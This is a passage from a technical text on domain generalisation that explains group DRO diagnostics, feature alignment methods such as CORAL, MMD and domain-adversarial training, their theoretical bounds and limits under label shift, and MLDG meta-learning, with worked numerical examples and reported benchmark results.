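Problems in training are easier to spot if the developer plots the group weights and each group's training and validation accuracy. If training accuracy is close to 100% in every group but validation accuracy is poor in one, as on CelebA under standard settings, the group weights have little effect and the model needs more regularisation. Validation accuracy for the worst group may also rise early and then decline. Idrissi and colleagues saw this with both group DRO and equal sampling, and their best group DRO models on Waterbirds came from around epoch 6 of 360. The obvious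 remedy is to keep the checkpoint from the peak.

The developer has reason to raise $C$ if the gap between training and validation performance is much larger in the small groups than in the large ones, and to lower it if the small groups start to do better than the large ones. If most of the weight goes to one group and its loss still doesn't fall, the group may be mislabelled or hard to learn, and the developer should look at its examples before training for longer.

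The validation curve can be unreliable when groups are small. With 20 validation examples in a group, a single image changes the group's accuracy by five points, so a checkpoint may score best by chance. Delzer and Bender found that a shortage of minority examples made the choice of settings unreliable for the methods they tested. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem on Waterbirds only because they built the dataset themselves and could put extra minority images in the validation set.

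## Training features that look alike in every environment

Group DRO changes how much each group counts in the loss, but it doesn't directly constrain the features the network learns. A network trained on slides from three hospitals can still learn features that encode each hospital's stain, and a classifier that uses them may fail at a hospital with a different stain. Feature alignment instead trains the feature extractor $\phi$ to produce features with roughly the same distribution in every training environment. The hope is that features distributed similarly across the three hospitals will have a similar distribution at a fourth.

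Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write the usual objective for domain adaptation as the risk on the training data plus a weight times the distance between training and target features. In domain generalisation, the penalty compares the training environments with each other instead:

$$\min_{w,\,\phi}\;\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\hat R_e(w\circ\phi)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{e<e'} D\big(\phi(P_e),\,\phi(P_{e'})\big).$$

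Here $\phi(P_e)$ is the distribution of features in environment $e$, $D$ is a discrepancy between two distributions, and the second sum runs over all pairs of environments.

Training minimises the prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times the average discrepancy, so a larger $\lambda$ gives alignment more weight relative to prediction. Suppose a network that uses the stain has a prediction loss of 0.20 and an average discrepancy of 0.5, while one that ignores it has 0.22 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 0.25 and 0.23, so the network that ignores the stain is better. With $\lambda = 0.01$ they are 0.205 and 0.221, so the network that uses it is better.

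### Four versions of the penalty

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices. These record how much each feature varies (on the diagonal) and how much each pair of features varies together (off the diagonal). *Deep CORAL* (2016) turned the comparison into a loss for training a deep network. For $d$ features and covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$, *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives it as

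$$D_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_1 - C_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Take two features, cell density and stain darkness, with

$$C_1=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_2=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_1-C_2=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the second hospital, the stain varies more and is less correlated with density. The squared entries sum to 1.72, and dividing by $4\times 2^2 = 16$ gives a loss of about 0.11. At each training step, the algorithm computes these matrices from a mini-batch from each environment, adds the loss to the prediction loss, and updates the network by gradient descent. A developer can apply the loss at several layers, each with its own weight, as *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021)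 describes.

The original loss does not compare averages. If the stain is much darker at one hospital but varies by the same amount, the two covariance matrices are equal and the loss is zero. The version in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison therefore also penalises the squared difference between the mean features. Even then, CORAL does not penalise differences in the shape of the distributions. If a feature is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability at one hospital and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 at another, the means and variances match. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges this limit but reports that the method works fairly well in practice.

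The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(z,z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width $\sigma$. The squared MMD between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

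$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,[k(z_P,z_P')] + \mathbb{E}\,[k(z_Q,z_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[k(z_P,z_Q)],$$

where $z_P$ and $z_P'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $z_Q$ and $z_Q'$ from $Q$. It compares the average similarity within each environment with the average similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the two distributions are the same, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) notes.

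Suppose one hospital supplies two patches with feature values 0 and 1, another supplies two with values 2 and 3, and $\sigma = 1$. The similarity within each hospital is 0.61, and the average similarity over the four pairs between hospitals is 0.22. The estimate is therefore $0.61 + 0.61 - 2\times 0.22 \approx 0.77$. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function from a certain class of smooth functions.

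Domain-adversarial training replaces the formula with a second classifier, which predicts the environment from the features. The resulting network is a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. For domain generalisation, one step goes as follows:

1. Draw a mini-batch from each training environment and compute its features.
2. Compute two losses, one for predicting the label and one for predicting the environment.
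3. Update the label classifier to lower the label loss, and the environment classifier to lower the environment loss.
4. Update the feature extractor to lower the label loss and raise the environment loss: $\theta_\phi \leftarrow \theta_\phi - \eta\,(\nabla L_{\text{label}} - \lambda\nabla L_{\text{env}})$.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) explains that without the minus sign in front of $\lambda$, gradient descent would make the features differ more between environments, because that makes the environment easier to predict. The paper inserts a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the environment classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back, so standard software can carry out all the updates in one pass. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the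 end point as a saddle point, where the loss is at a minimum in some parameters and a maximum in others. If there are three equally common hospitals and the features are fully aligned, the environment classifier does no better than chance, with an accuracy of 33% and a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) adapted this method to domain generalisation under the name G2DM. G2DM trains one classifier per training environment to distinguish that environment from all the others. Ten environments therefore need ten classifiers, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair.

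Class-conditional alignment compares features only within a class, so that features of tumour patches from one hospital resemble those of tumour patches from another, and likewise for healthy patches. The adversarial version is class-conditional DANN (CDANN). Albuquerque and colleagues describe one earlier implementation, which trains a separate environment classifier for each class. A developer can also compute CORAL or the MMD class by class. All these methods need labels from every environment, which are available in domain generalisation but usually not in domain adaptation.

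### From two environments to a new one

The usual theoretical argument for alignment starts from the H-divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions look to a given set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, define it as

$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q) = \sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\,\big|\Pr\nolimits_P(h(x)=1) - \Pr\nolimits_Q(h(x)=1)\big|.$$

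If some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ outputs 1 for 70% of patches from hospital 1 and 20% from hospital 2, the divergence is at least 0.5. If patches from the two hospitals were equally common, the same classifier could tell them apart with 75% accuracy, since it would be right on 70% of patches from hospital 1 and 80% from hospital 2. The accuracy of DANN's environment classifier can therefore be used to estimate the divergence. The estimate depends on how flexible that classifier is. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only constant classifiers, the divergence between any two hospitals is zero.

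Ben-David and colleagues used a related divergence, $d_{\text{pair}}$, to bound the error in a target environment by the error in a training environment. In the version that Johansson and colleagues use, with $R$ standing for the error rate,

$$R_{\text{target}}(h) \;\le\; R_{\text{train}}(h) \;+\; d_{\text{pair}} \;+\; J, \qquad J = \min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\,\big[R_{\text{train}}(h') + R_{\text{target}}(h')\big].$$

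The first term is the training error. The second, the divergence, is the largest difference between the two environments in how often two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. The third, $J$, is the lowest total error that any single classifier achieves across both environments. For example, if the three terms are 5%, 10% and 2%, the target error is at most 17%. Estimating the first two terms from a finite sample adds a margin to this bound, which shrinks as the sample grows.

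To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $J$. In the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target exceeds their rate in training by at most $d_{\text{pair}}$. In training, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these quantities gives the bound.

Alignment methods apply the bound to features instead of raw inputs and lower its first two terms. The third term also depends on the features, but computing it requires target labels. Johansson and colleagues prove that moving from inputs to features can never lower $J$ and may raise it, because a classifier that sees only the features has less information.

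Albuquerque and colleagues extended this reasoning to new environments. They first proved that if no two training environments differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in H-divergence, no two mixtures of them do either. This holds because, as with risk, the chance of any event in a mixture is a weighted average of its chances in the training environments. If a classifier outputs 1 for 30% to 34% of patches at each hospital, it does the same for 30% to 34% of patches in any mixture.

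Now take any new environment and find the mixture of training environments closest to it, with weights $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$. Call the divergence between the two $\gamma$. The bound is

$$R_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \sum_{e=1}^{m}\pi_e R_e(h) \;+\; \gamma \;+\; \varepsilon \;+\; \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the labelling rule in the new environment and the rule in the mixture. This last term comes from Zhao and colleagues, who used it to replace $J$. Suppose the error is 5% at every training hospital, $\varepsilon = 0.04$, and the labelling rules agree. A new hospital inside the convex hull has $\gamma = 0$, so its error is at most 9%. For a hospital with $\gamma = 0.30$, the guarantee is only 39%.

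Training can lower the errors and $\varepsilon$, because both depend only on data from the training environments, but it cannot directly lower $\gamma$, the distance to the convex hull. Collecting data from more varied hospitals makes it more likely that a new hospital lies near some mixture of the training hospitals.

Alignment might also lower $\gamma$ indirectly, and Albuquerque and colleagues have some evidence that it does. They used PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and trained networks on three styles at a time, holding out the fourth. They then trained new classifiers to distinguish pairs of styles using the learned features. In most cases, the held-out style was harder to distinguish from the training styles with G2DM than with ERM. Alignment doesn't guarantee this, though, because a network can learn to ignore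 the difference between pink and purple stains and still react to a blue one.

G2DM also helped on a task where the labelling rules probably differed: classifying emotions as positive, neutral or negative from recordings of 15 people's brain activity. It reached 55.8% accuracy on new people, compared with 52.0% for ERM. People differ in how their brain signals relate to their emotions, so $\Delta$ is unlikely to be zero.

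### Perfect alignment with opposite labels

Zhao and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that alignment and a low training error aren't enough. In environment 1, the input $x$ is uniform on $(-1, 0)$ and the label is 1 when $x > -\tfrac12$. In environment 2, $x$ is uniform on $(1, 2)$ and the label is 1 when $x < \tfrac32$. The rule that predicts 1 when $x$ lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ is correct in both environments.

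A feature extractor that adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones makes the features uniform on $(0, 1)$ in both environments, so CORAL, the MMD and the H-divergence are all zero. But the label is 1 for features above $\tfrac12$ in environment 1 and for features below $\tfrac12$ in environment 2. Any prediction from a given feature value is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so a classifier's two error rates always sum to 1. The bound still holds, but $J$ has risen from 0 to 1, so the bound no longer limits the error.

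One rule labelled the original inputs correctly in both environments. The conflict arose because the extractor gave the same feature value to inputs with different labels. $P(Y \mid \phi(X))$ can therefore differ between environments even when $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same.

The distance $|x - \tfrac12|$ is a better feature in this example. It is uniform on $(\tfrac12, \tfrac32)$ in both environments, and in both the label is 1 when the distance is below 1. This feature is also perfectly aligned, so the discrepancy can't be used to distinguish it from the bad ones, which requires labels from both environments.

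The example affects adaptation and domain generalisation differently. In adaptation, environment 2 has no labels, so a network with the bad features can reach zero training error and zero discrepancy and still get every target example wrong. In domain generalisation, if both are training environments, the bad features give an average training error of 50%, which the prediction loss penalises heavily. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reworks the example with four environments and presents it as a failure of alignment in domain generalisation. However, the labels conflict between its two training environments, so the prediction loss would expose the problem.

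No such check exists for the new environment, as with the dense, pale patches at the fourth hospital. Johansson and colleagues give an example in which even perfect alignment with the new environment doesn't help. The extractor can keep only one of two features, $a$ and $b$, which always have opposite signs in training and the same sign in the new environment. The label is 1 when $b$ is positive. Each feature has the same distribution everywhere, and either one allows zero training error, since the classifier can predict 1 when $b$ is positive or when $a$ is negative. But a network that kept $a$ is wrong every time in the new environment.

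### A limit when label shares differ

Alignment also conflicts with accuracy when the classes are more common in some environments than in others. Suppose 50% of patients are positive at hospital 1 and 90% at hospital 2, and the features have exactly the same distribution at both. A classifier that sees only the features then calls the same share of patients positive at each hospital. Call this share $p$. If $p$ differs from the true share, at least that difference must be errors, so the error rate is at least $|p - 0.5|$ at hospital 1 and $|p - 0.9|$ at hospital 2. Whatever $p$ is,

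$$R_1 + R_2 \;\ge\; |p - 0.5| + |p - 0.9| \;\ge\; 0.4.$$

The average error is therefore at least 20%, even if a doctor could diagnose every patient perfectly from the images. In the pneumonia study, where the shares were 1.2% and 34.2%, the two errors would add up to at least 33%.

The limit is weaker when alignment is imperfect. If the chance of any event differs by at most $\delta$ between the two feature distributions, the shares classified as positive also differ by at most $\delta$, and the errors sum to at least $0.4 - \delta$. Perfect prediction therefore requires feature distributions that differ by at least 0.4, so a large $\lambda$ conflicts with accuracy. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version using the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Their bound is looser, guaranteeing only that the errors in this example sum to at least 0.07.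 *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes, and to adversarial methods whose environment classifier also takes the network's predictions as input.

To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues used DANN to adapt a digit classifier between three datasets with different shares of each digit. In all four tasks they plot, accuracy on the target dataset rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in how the digits look, so label shares may not explain the whole decline.

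When label shares differ between the training environments, a developer can detect the conflict in advance, because the label counts at each hospital are enough to compute the limit for every pair. The label share at the new hospital is unknown, though, so the features may be well aligned there too and still be of little use.

### Three replies

The most direct reply is class-conditional alignment, which removes the conflict with label shares. If the features were simply the correct label, they would have the same distribution within each class at every hospital, whatever the share of sick patients. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this condition generalised label shift:

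$$P_1\big(\phi(X)\mid Y=y\big) = P_2\big(\phi(X)\mid Y=y\big)\quad\text{for every class } y.$$

Ordinary label shift requires the same of the raw inputs. This is far less realistic, because X-rays from two scanners look different even when the disease is the same. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that when the condition holds for the features, the error rates in the two environments sum to at most twice the error rate on the worst class in training. If the model misses 5% of sick patients and wrongly flags 3% of healthy ones in the training environment, its error rates in the two environments sum to at most 10%.

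Training can enforce this condition only across the training environments, and the developer has to assume that it also holds in the new one. The condition is also not always desirable. In the earlier covariate shift example, density predicts tumour in the same way at both hospitals, but dense patches are more common at hospital A. As a result, 89% of tumour patches are dense at A and 67% at B. Class-conditional alignment would therefore penalise density, as would alignment of the overall distribution. Both can remove a useful feature merely because it is more common at one site.

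A developer can also correct for different label shares by reweighting before aligning. To make hospital 1 resemble hospital 2 in the example above, each positive patient counts $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ times and each negative patient $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ times. Between training environments, the developer can compute these weights directly from the labels. For a target without labels, Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate them from how often the model confuses each pair of classes in training and how often it predicts each class on unlabelled target data. Domain generalisation provides no target data, so reweighting can't correct for the label share at the new hospital. Matching the reweighted distributions also doesn't ensure that each class matches the same class in the other environment, unless the classes form separate clusters in feature space.

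Johansson and colleagues argue that requiring equal distributions is often unnecessary. A classifier needs training examples of each kind of patient it will be used on, but each kind doesn't have to be as common in the training data as in the target data. It is therefore enough for the target's features to fall in regions that the training features also cover, which is a condition on the supports of the distributions. Their measure is the share of target data minus the share of training data in regions where training data are scarce and target data are more common. If those regions contain 2% of training patients and 30% of target patients, the measure is 0.28.

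The MMD can be larger when the training data fully cover the target than when they miss part of it, as a pair of examples from Johansson and colleagues shows. They also found that when label shares differed and the environments partly overlapped, training on the labelled data alone often did better than alignment. However, nobody can check in advance which regions a new environment's features will fall in.

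### Recent work on shifts in both classes and appearance

Two papers from 2026 deal with environments that differ in both how common each class is and how it looks. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, split the gap between the training risk and the risk in a new environment into two parts:

$$R_{\text{new}} \;\le\; R_{\text{train}} \;+\; \sum_{c}\big|s_{\text{new}}(c) - s_{\text{train}}(c)\big|\,R_{\text{train},c} \;+\; L\sum_{c}s_{\text{new}}(c)\,W_c.$$

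Here $s(c)$ is the share of class $c$, and $R_{\text{train},c}$ is the training risk on that class. $W_c$ is the distance between the class's features in training and in the new environment, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. Suppose the share of positive patients rises from 50% to 90%, and the model has a risk of 0.05 on positive patients and 0.20 on negative ones. The first sum is $0.4\times 0.05 + 0.4\times 0.20 = 0.10$. If the model had a risk of 0.01 on each class, the same change in shares would add 0.008. Label shift therefore has little effect on the risk of a model that is accurate on every class.

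To lower the second sum, Yeom and colleagues pull each example's features towards the average for its class in other environments and push them away from the averages for other classes. They tested this on VLCS, which contains photographs of five kinds of object from four collections. Adding this class-conditional alignment loss to ERM raised average accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%, and accuracy on the worst collection from 64.3% to 66.9%. Adding simulated shifts and mixed pairs of examples to the training raised the average to 81.0%. More than half of the total gain came from the alignment loss, although this breakdown covers only one dataset.

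Yeom and colleagues' theoretical argument for the alignment loss is weaker than it looks. The bound that connects the loss to the feature distances includes the diameter of the feature space, the largest distance between any two feature vectors. The average distance between distributions can't exceed this diameter, so the bound holds however badly the features are aligned. They also find a correlation of 0.69 between the alignment loss and the drop in accuracy from training to new collections, but they took a measurement every ten steps within the same training runs, so the points aren't independent.

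Cao, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, argue against aligning overall feature distributions when classes are imbalanced. Suppose pneumonia is the most common condition at hospital A and cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, is the most common at hospital B. The easiest way to align the two hospitals' features may be to give pneumonia at A the same features as cardiomegaly at B. Their method, NDCL, instead aligns the average prediction for each class across environments and adds a loss that pushes examples of different classes apart. The table shows accuracy in per cent under mild imbalance. The rare classes are those with the fewest training examples.

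| Method | VLCS, average | VLCS, rare classes | PACS, average | PACS, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.4 | 58.6 | 82.2 | 71.5 |
| CORAL | 75.8 | 60.8 | 82.8 | 72.6 |
| MMD | 76.2 | 57.5 | 82.2 | 70.7 |
| DANN | 76.7 | 62.8 | 82.8 | 76.1 |
| NDCL | 78.0 | 61.9 | 85.7 | 79.4 |

NDCL has the highest average on both datasets, but the table doesn't show the harm from alignment that we would expect from the hospital example. DANN did better than ERM in every column, including on rare classes, and CORAL did slightly better as well. The prediction loss may prevent the worst mismatches, since confusing pneumonia with cardiomegaly would raise it. The imbalance may also have been too mild to cause much harm.

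In a harder test on OfficeHome, which contains images of everyday objects in four styles, Cao and colleagues gave each style a different mix of common and rare classes. NDCL scored 55.7%, compared with 52.3% for ERM. Removing only the alignment of predictions lowered NDCL's score to 53.4%, while removing only the loss that separates classes lowered it to 51.7%. Separating classes therefore helped more than aligning them across environments.

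### Settings and signs of failure

The weight $\lambda$ has no natural scale, because a CORAL loss of 0.1 isn't comparable to an environment loss of 0.1. A sensible approach is to try zero and values across several orders of magnitude, and to plot the prediction loss and the discrepancy separately. If a larger $\lambda$ lowers the discrepancy and barely changes the prediction loss, the network is probably discarding information that isn't needed for the task. If the prediction loss rises sharply, the penalty is removing features that matter for the task, and the developer should check whether label shares differ between environments.

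Each training step needs examples from several environments so that their features can be compared. Albuquerque and colleagues draw a mini-batch of the same size from each environment. Class-conditional methods also need several examples of each class per environment. If 1.2% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, most batches of 32 images from that hospital contain no cases. Sampling the classes in equal proportions solves this and also removes differences in label share, but the network then sees the same few rare cases repeatedly.

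Small batches make the discrepancy noisy. A network with 2,048 features has a covariance matrix with about two million distinct entries, and 32 images can't estimate these well. To measure this noise, a developer can split one hospital's images into two random halves and compute the discrepancy between them, using batches of the usual size. If the discrepancy between hospitals is no larger than this, further alignment can remove little.

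The MMD depends heavily on the kernel width. In the earlier example with feature values 0 and 1 at one hospital and 2 and 3 at the other, the squared MMD was 0.77 with $\sigma = 1$. With $\sigma = 10$, all four patches look nearly identical, and the squared MMD falls to 0.03. With $\sigma = 0.1$, each patch looks completely different from the others, even within a hospital, and the squared MMD is practically zero. A network could therefore seem well aligned only because the width was too large or too small.

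The usual choice of width is the median distance between all pairs of points, here 1.5, which gives 0.72. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call this rule a safe choice in many circumstances but note that little theory explains why. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) finds that smaller widths typically make it harder to detect a difference. Both papers study tests of whether two fixed samples differ. During training the features keep changing, so the developer should recompute the width regularly or add up kernels of several widths.

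Collapsed features are one sign of failure. A feature extractor that gives every image the same features has zero discrepancy by any measure, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and it also satisfies class-conditional alignment. Full collapse is easy to spot because the prediction loss stays at the level of guessing, about 0.69 for two equally common classes. Shrinkage is harder to notice. If every feature becomes ten times smaller, the covariances become a hundred times smaller and the CORAL loss ten thousand times smaller, but the features still contain just as much information about the hospital. The classifier can compensate for the smaller features with larger weights. Plotting the average size of the features reveals the problem, and rescaling them to a fixed variance before computing the discrepancy prevents it.

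Adversarial training can also become unstable, with the environment classifier's accuracy oscillating. Albuquerque and colleagues found that convergence with a gradient reversal layer depended heavily on the settings. They instead alternated between updating the classifiers and the feature extractor, and passed the features through a random projection to make the environments harder to tell apart. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), on speech synthesis, notes that a single unusual example can also cause instability by producing a very large gradient from the environment classifier. Limiting the size of that gradient prevents the instability.

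An environment classifier at chance level doesn't prove that the features are aligned, because it may be too weak or poorly trained. To check, the developer can freeze the features and train a new, more flexible classifier to predict which hospital each image came from. If it beats chance on held-out images, the features still contain information about the hospital. Repeating the test within each class shows whether that information goes beyond differences in how common each class is at each hospital.

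Good feature alignment across the training environments doesn't show when to stop training. With an older network, AlexNet, G2DM's average accuracy on PACS was 73.5% when Albuquerque and colleagues chose the stopping point using the new style. It was 68.8% when they used the loss on held-out images from the training styles, and 65.6% when they used accuracy on those images. On sketches, the hardest style, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 51.0% using the loss and 49.5% using accuracy. With a newer network, ResNet-18, the average fell by only about two points.

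## Training with simulated shifts inside each mini-batch

Feature alignment makes features similar across the training environments, but it doesn't test whether a change that helps at two hospitals also helps at a third. Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization (MLDG), proposed by Li, Yang and colleagues (2018) in *Learning to Generalize*, adds such a test to every training step. It holds out some of the training environments as if they were new, and updates the model so that learning from the others also lowers the loss on the held-out ones.

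### One step of MLDG

With three training hospitals, one step goes as follows:

1. Split the hospitals at random into a virtual training part and a virtual test part, for example hospitals 1 and 2 against hospital 3, and draw examples from all three.
2. Compute the average loss $F(\theta)$ over the virtual training hospitals and its gradient $F'(\theta)$.
3. Take a virtual step with a copy of the parameters: $\theta' = \theta - \alpha F'(\theta)$.
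4. Compute the copy's average loss on the virtual test hospitals, $G(\theta')$.
5. Discard the copy and update the original parameters to lower both losses: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta\big[F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta')\big]$.

Over many steps, every hospital takes its turn in the virtual test. For a given split, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; F(\theta) + \beta\, G\big(\theta - \alpha F'(\theta)\big),$$

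where $\alpha$ is the size of the virtual step and $\beta$ the weight of the virtual test. If $\alpha = 0$, the copy is the same as the original and the objective is an ordinary weighted loss.

The idea comes from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine proposed in 2017 for learning new tasks from a few labelled examples. MAML takes a gradient step on a task, then measures the loss on the same task, and looks for starting parameters that make such steps work well. At test time, the developer takes a few steps using the labelled examples from the new task. MLDG uses different environments for the step and the measurement, and the developer has nothing to fine-tune on at test time, so they deploy $\theta$ unchanged.

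Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018) object in *MetaReg* that an objective designed for fast adaptation may not be effective when no examples from the new environment are available. MLDG does measure the virtual test loss at parameters $\theta'$ that nobody will use. But when $\alpha$ is small, $\theta'$ is close to $\theta$, and the objective can be interpreted more simply, without adaptation.

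### A reward for gradients that agree

For a small virtual step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$G\big(\theta - \alpha F'(\theta)\big) \approx G(\theta) - \alpha\, F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta),$$

so the objective is approximately

$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta).$$

The first two terms are the loss on all the environments. The third is a reward. It is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, which means the same parameter change lowers the loss in both parts of the split.

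Suppose a model has one weight for cell density and one for stain darkness. At the virtual training hospitals the gradient is $(-1, -2)$, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and raising the stain weight lowers it more. At the virtual test hospital the gradient is $(-1, 2)$, so raising the stain weight increases the loss. The dot product of the two gradients is $1 - 4 = -3$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the virtual step raises the test loss by about 0.3. If the training gradient were $(-1, 0)$, so that only density mattered, the dot product would be 1 and the step would lower the test loss by about 0.1. The reward therefore favours parameters at which the same changes lower the loss at both the training and test hospitals.

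### When the solution differs from ERM

A one-parameter example shows how little the reward may change. Suppose the best parameter is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, with losses

$$F(\theta) = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2, \qquad G(\theta) = \tfrac12(\theta-3)^2.$$

The plain sum is lowest at $\theta = 2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the virtual step gives $\theta' = 0.9\,\theta + 0.1$, so MLDG minimises $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac12(0.9\,\theta - 2.9)^2$. The derivative, $1.81\,\theta - 3.61$, is zero at about 1.994. Swapping the two environments moves the minimum to about 2.006. If both splits are equally common, MLDG minimises the average of the two objectives, which is lowest at exactly 2, the ERM solution.

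This happens because $F + G = (\theta-2)^2 + 1$ and $F'\cdot G' = (\theta-2)^2 - 1$. Subtracting a tenth of the second from the first gives a shallower curve with its minimum still at $\theta = 2$. The small difference with a single split comes from a term in $\alpha^2$ that the expansion leaves out. The method settles at $\theta = 2$ even though the gradients there, $+1$ and $-1$, point in opposite directions. With one parameter and two conflicting optima, there is no nearby solution with better gradient agreement.

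The solution can move if the losses have different curvature. If $G$ is four times as steep, $G(\theta) = 2(\theta-3)^2$, the plain sum is lowest at 2.60, while MLDG averaged over both splits gives 2.71. The MLDG solution is closer to the minimum of $G$ at 3, but the example gives no reason to expect it to work better in a new environment.

Large networks cause the same problem for MLDG as for group DRO. Once a network fits every training example, its losses and gradients are almost zero, so the MLDG objective is nearly the same for a fit that uses density as for one that uses the stain. MLDG can still affect which fit training reaches, or which model results if the developer stops training early. Experiments are needed to show whether that effect is useful.

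### Results on images

Li and colleagues trained AlexNet on three of the four PACS styles at a time and tested it on the fourth. Average accuracy was 67.24% with pooled training and 70.01% with MLDG. Setting $\alpha = 0$, which removes the virtual step and keeps everything else, gave 67.93%, so the step accounted for about two points of the 2.8-point gain. Applying MLDG only to the last, fully connected layers gave 68.89%.

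They don't report how much results varied between runs, and later studies found a smaller gain. Balaji and colleagues reran the pooled baseline with the same network, learning rate and batch size, and it reached 69.28%, 0.7 points below MLDG. In *Domain Generalization via Model-Agnostic Learning of Semantic Features*, Dou, Castro and colleagues (2019) ran both methods and found a gain of 0.8 points. The table shows accuracy in per cent on each held-out style.

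| Held-out style | Li and colleagues, pooled | Li and colleagues, MLDG | Dou and colleagues, pooled | Dou and colleagues, MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 64.91 | 66.23 | 67.60 | 69.19 |
| Cartoon | 64.28 | 66.88 | 68.87 | 70.66 |
| Photo | 86.67 | 88.00 | 89.20 | 90.36 |
| Sketch | 53.08 | 58.96 | 61.13 | 59.89 |
| Average | 67.24 | 70.01 | 71.70 | 72.52 |

More than half of the original gain came from sketches, but in the rerun MLDG reduced performance on sketches by more than the variation between runs. The gains on the other three styles persisted. *Learning to Balance Specificity and Invariance for In and Out of Domain* (2020) notes that the official split of PACS into training and validation images changed after MetaReg, so comparisons across papers need extra care.

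### Results on control tasks

MLDG doesn't depend on the type of model or loss, so Li and colleagues also applied it to reinforcement learning, where a small network learns to control a system by trial and error. In Cart-Pole, the network balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right and scores one point per time step, up to 200. They simulated nine pole lengths, trained on six chosen at random, tested on the other three, and repeated this ten times.

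MLDG scored 165 on average and pooled training 97, but the pooled scores had a spread of 73, compared with 3 for MLDG. If that spread is a standard deviation over the ten repeats, the pooled average is uncertain by about 23 points. Training on a single random pole length scored 134, so pooling was a weak baseline here. Li and colleagues suggest that averaging rewards over distinct problems can hurt. In a second version, which varied both the pole length and the mass of the cart, MLDG scored 171 and pooled training 144, each with a spread of about 10. This comparison is more convincing because the baseline was steadier, although the gap is smaller.

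In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to roll back up one slope to gain enough speed for the other, and the height of the mountains varies. MLDG and pooled training each failed in 5% of games. In the games they finished, MLDG needed 126 steps on average and pooled training 141. An older method that separates shared from environment-specific parameters needed 124 steps but failed in 8% of games.

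Li and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement between the two gradients by including the cosine of the angle between them in the objective. This scored 68.43% on PACS and 130 on Cart-Pole with varying pole lengths, both worse than MLDG. On Mountain Car it never failed but took 312 steps. Another variant, which penalises the size of the virtual test gradient, had the best score on that version of Cart-Pole, 175, but failed every game of Mountain Car. Interpreting the objective through gradients explains what it does to first order, but these results don't show a simple way to improve it.

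### Learning a penalty, or changing the virtual test

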